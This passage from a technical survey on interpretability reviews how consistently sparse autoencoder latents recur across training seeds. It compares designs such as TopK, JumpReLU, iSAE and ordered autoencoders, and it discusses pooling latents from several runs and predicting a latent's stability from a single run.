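| HierarchicalTopK / TopK | 0.876 / 0.882 | 64 / 48 | 71.6% / 56.0% |
| JumpReLU / TopK | 0.884 / 0.882 | 58 / 48 | 62.0% / 56.0% |
| JumpReLU / TopK | 0.902 / 0.902 | 93 / 80 | 60.2% / 49.9% |

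TopK has fewer stable latents in every pair, so its better reconstruction at equal L0 doesn't explain its lower consistency. The other designs give up sparsity. The L1-trained autoencoder reconstructs slightly less well than TopK even with far more active latents, and explaining a single token means reading 91 latents instead of 32. JumpReLU gives up much less. At an explained variance of 0.902, it has 16% more active latents than TopK and its consistency is 10 points higher.

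HierarchicalTopK may offer the best trade-off of the three. It gains about as much over TopK as the L1-trained design does, with only a third more active latents. A linear extrapolation from the two L1 settings suggests that an L1-trained autoencoder would need an L0 of about 116 to reach 0.876, and that about 72% of its latents would then be stable. That is about the same consistency as HierarchicalTopK, but with 1.8 times as many active latents. The estimate is weak because it rests on only two points.

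Some of the L1-trained design's reconstruction loss may be repairable, because shrinking the coefficients lowers explained variance even if the decoder vectors point the right way. Refitting only the active coefficients by least squares would leave the cosines between runs unchanged and could only improve the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues report no such refit, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.833 and 0.892 comes from the dictionary itself.

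Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency in their own runs, where designs with similar reconstruction differed widely in PW-MCC, but they don't rule one out elsewhere. Their finding is compatible with the GPT-2 results, where the designs in the last four rows of the table also reconstruct about equally well but differ in stability. TopK was more consistent than L1 in their runs, and if it also reconstructs better on Pythia, as it does on GPT-2, then choosing it over L1 involves no trade-off between the two measures in their setup.

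Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make TopK more consistent by changing what counts as an error. The usual squared error gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, and they suspected that unstable latents lie in such directions. With $r$ for the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, they trained on

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-a}\, r, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

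where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the inverse well behaved. At $a = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, and at $a = 1$ it measures the error in each direction relative to the variance there. Raising $a$ could reduce the unstable share, but it also cut explained variance substantially. They had no more luck with archetypal autoencoders, a design for vision models that ties decoder vectors to examples from the training data. On text activations they couldn't get competitive reconstruction from it.

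### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the trade-off with only one method, which requires several training runs, though a modest number was enough. They pooled the latents of TopK autoencoders from different seeds and dropped any latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. Then they built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probability and tuned it on about 2 million tokens. The new dictionary reached almost the same explained variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder, with far fewer unstable latents.

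On SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, the pooled dictionary scored slightly better when a single latent had to identify a concept (0.673 against 0.656) and on automatic explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly worse on two tests that switch off latents to remove a chosen concept (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

Only part of the pooled dictionary can consist of stable latents. One run has about 8,550 of them, and since each recurs in at least 95% of the other runs, pooling more runs should add only a few hundred. The other 7,000 or so places must go to latents that recur less reliably. This fits the reappearance probabilities before tuning, which were as low as about 0.3. Pooling therefore removes the latents that almost never recur but adds few stable ones. The paper also notes that its result doesn't show that a single training run could achieve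 the same.

### A dictionary that also fixes the activations

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, instead change how a single autoencoder is trained. They modify TopK slightly and call the result an identifiable sparse autoencoder, or iSAE. They claim that both versions of iSAE are more stable than standard TopK autoencoders and have lower reconstruction error.

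One change in iSAE lets activations be negative. Ordinary TopK keeps the largest values, while iSAE keeps the values furthest from zero, with their signs. With $k = 2$, iSAE turns the values 3.1, −2.8, 2.4 and 0.2 into 3.1, −2.8, 0 and 0. One latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite, which would take an ordinary autoencoder two latents. This alone could lower the reconstruction error, since it frees latents for other directions.

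Another change concerns how similar the latents that are active together may be. Nelson and colleagues start from the restricted isometry property, a condition from signal processing. It requires that, for every sufficiently sparse code $z$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

A small $\delta$ means that any few decoder vectors are nearly at right angles. Two latents with a cosine of 0.7, for example, force $\delta$ to be at least 0.7. The condition limits how far two codes for the same input can differ. If both reconstruct $x$ to within $\varepsilon$, their reconstructions are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the left-hand inequality, applied to the difference of the codes, gives

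$$\lVert z - z'\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the codes differ by at most $2.8\,\varepsilon$. The spark condition guarantees only that two different codes don't give exactly the same output, so it gives no such bound when the reconstruction is imperfect.

Checking the property for every possible set of latents is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets formed by combining the active latents of two actual inputs. They found that trained dictionaries approximately meet this weaker condition. Their theory still needs data varied enough that each latent is sometimes the only one two inputs share. Features that always appear together remain a problem for iSAE, as they are for the uniqueness theorem behind TopK.

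Nelson and colleagues also prove that two runs can share a dictionary and still have different activations. With the earlier dictionary of $e_1$, $e_2$ and their midpoint $e_3$, one encoder could represent an input as one unit each of $e_1$ and $e_2$, and another as two units of $e_3$. All the measures in the first table except Paulo and Belrose's compare only decoder vectors, so these runs would score as identical. This is a reason to compare activations too, though the problem may be small in practice for stable latents, since the activations of matched latents correlated strongly in Lim and colleagues' runs.

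### Ordered latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the Matryoshka design from a handful of nested sections to every possible length. Their ordered autoencoder has to reconstruct the input from the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\ell}\rVert^2,$$

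where $\hat{x}_{\ell}$ uses only those active latents that are among the first $\ell$, and $p(\ell)$ sets the weight of each length. Common features should move to the front, because they reduce the error at the most lengths.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, this loss recovers the true features in order of frequency. The proof assumes the spark condition and a dictionary that is already unique up to order, so the loss only has to fix the order. Measures such as PW-MCC ignore order, so the theorem can't explain any gain in them. Such a gain may occur because the added reconstruction tasks leave fewer equally good dictionaries.

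On synthetic data, the ordered design did improve agreement across seeds. Wang and colleagues used 100 true features in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some much more common than others. They trained each design with ten seeds. The first two columns give mean matched cosines.

| Design | Agreement between seeds | Match to the true features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
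| Matryoshka, fixed sections | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random sections | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.0309 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The ordered runs agree about as much as they would if their errors were independent, since 0.814 × 0.814 is 0.66. In the other designs, runs agree with each other more than with the truth, so they must share some of the same wrong directions. Agreement between seeds therefore overstates how well these designs recover the truth.

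In a second synthetic test, modelled on one by Song and colleagues, the ordered design was only about as consistent as TopK and Matryoshka, and its reconstruction error was higher. The first test also used a schedule that froze latents one by one from the front, which Wang and colleagues didn't use on Gemma.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents and $k = 80$, the ordered autoencoders were less consistent overall than both Matryoshka versions, and only their leading latents were more consistent. Their lead over the random-section version disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70m it disappeared after about 128 latents, and the fixed-section version was more consistent than the ordered one. Matryoshka is also a weak baseline, because Song and colleagues found it much less consistent than plain TopK on the same layer of Gemma. The ordered design is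 therefore promising for a short list of important latents, but not yet for a whole dictionary.

Wang and colleagues also compared Pythia-70m runs trained on two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. Agreement and order were both roughly 0.1 to 0.2 lower than between runs on the same collection, which suggests that results from shared data overstate how well dictionaries from separate projects would match. When the runs on different text started from the same seed, the ordered design's agreement rose to 0.8, apparently because its later latents had barely moved from their starting directions.

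### What the unstable latents contribute

The choice of design would matter less if unstable latents had little effect, because a researcher could then ignore them. In the main TopK runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents make up about 10% of the dictionary but a smaller part of any one reconstruction. Of the 64 latents active on an average token, about 3 are unstable and 38 are stable, as estimated by multiplying the number of latents in each group by their firing rates.

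In the masking experiment, removing four unstable latents did less harm than removing one stable latent, even though the four fire on 0.72% of tokens in total and the stable one on only 0.44%. This confirms that each unstable latent contributes little. The result also held when Gerasimov and colleagues rescaled the damaged reconstruction to its original length, which rules out loss of magnitude as the cause.

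A dictionary built only from the least reproducible latents in the pool also did poorly. After the same brief tuning, it reconstructed the activations worse than an autoencoder that started from random weights. Unstable latents therefore seem useful mainly as a supplement to stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often learn different vectors for the same subspace. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run, and it worked almost equally well in another, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.7 in both.

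A shared subspace is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. The subspace takes up about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two sets of vectors drawn separately from the same lopsided distribution would also share their main directions. So the result rules out latents that point anywhere at random, but it doesn't show whether the runs represent the same features with different vectors or learn different features from a larger set in the same subspace.

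The synthetic model with 20 features in one plane shows how the first possibility could arise. Each input was the sum of eight features at strength 1, and more than one set of directions within the plane can reconstruct these inputs.

But rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation, at least if Gerasimov and colleagues used their usual threshold of 0.7, which counts two latents as a match when they are within about 46 degrees of each other. If 20 latents were scattered around a plane, nearly every one would match a latent in another run by chance, but these latents recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many of them must therefore lie partly outside the plane or serve some other purpose, which is plausible because three vectors with non-negative activations are enough to reach every point of a plane. GPT-2's unstable latents occupy hundreds of dimensions, where accidental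 matches aren't a concern, so rotation alone could explain their instability.

In the small model, Gerasimov and colleagues also used the unstable latents to recover some of the 20 features. On inputs with exactly one active unstable latent, they added the reconstruction error back to that latent's decoder vector, which gives the missing true feature if the other latents are correct. They then clustered the corrected vectors. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, and retraining the encoder around the new vectors didn't improve explained variance.

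### Explanations that look good on random weights

Ease of explanation is a poor test of unstable latents' worth. When Gerasimov and colleagues scored automatic explanations of the latents, perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable ones. The wording of the explanations also differed enough that OpenAI's GPT-5, after seeing 100 labelled examples, sorted 100 new explanations into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

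Explanation scores can't replace a check across seeds, as the control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 shows. The share of stable latents fell sharply at a wide range of cosine thresholds, yet many latents still got high explanation scores. Even without training, the network's activations depend on the words in the input, and a latent that responds to a word or word fragment is easy to describe.

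On this basis, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability across seeds as a filter for latents that don't reflect what the model has learned. The filter is better at rejecting latents than at approving them, because, as Song and colleagues warn, a highly consistent dictionary can still yield explanations that are plausible but wrong about how the model works. It also discards some latents that are useful for reconstruction.

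### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many seeds to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues fitted a classifier that checks for them with less compute, using six statistics from a single run. The statistics are how often the latent fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction error grows without it, how crowded it is, the length of its encoder vector, and its bias. Computing them requires the trained weights and 1.31 million tokens of text.

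They judge the prediction by its AUROC, the probability that a random stable latent scores higher than a random unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Pythia-70m at $k = 64$, the six statistics together reached 0.869, while firing rate alone reached only 0.610.

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 | 0.002 |
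| Mean activation | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Firing rate | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

A latent's contribution to reconstruction predicts its stability well, which agrees with the masking experiment on GPT-2. But it adds almost no predictive power beyond the other five statistics, so those must already carry much the same information.

An AUROC of 0.869 is high enough to filter a list of latents but too low to establish that any particular one is stable. If the scores of stable and unstable latents follow two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that lets through 10% of the unstable latents would keep about 62% of the stable ones. About 95% of the latents that pass would be stable, compared with 76% before filtering. Filtering would work less well on a real list, because Lim and colleagues left out latents with a match in only one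 of the two other runs, and those are the hardest to classify.

Fitting the classifier still requires training several seeds once, but it can then be used on other models. When fitted on Pythia-70m, it had an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410m, within 0.012 of classifiers fitted on those models. On GPT-2 it reached 0.772, against 0.823 for GPT-2's own classifier, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled each statistic to its typical range in GPT-2. Without rescaling, it reached 0.414, worse than guessing, because contributions to reconstruction vary 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70m and overwhelmed the other statistics. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK autoencoders, at one layer per model. The classifier also did worse in their failed runs at $k = 256$, with an AUROC of 0.708.
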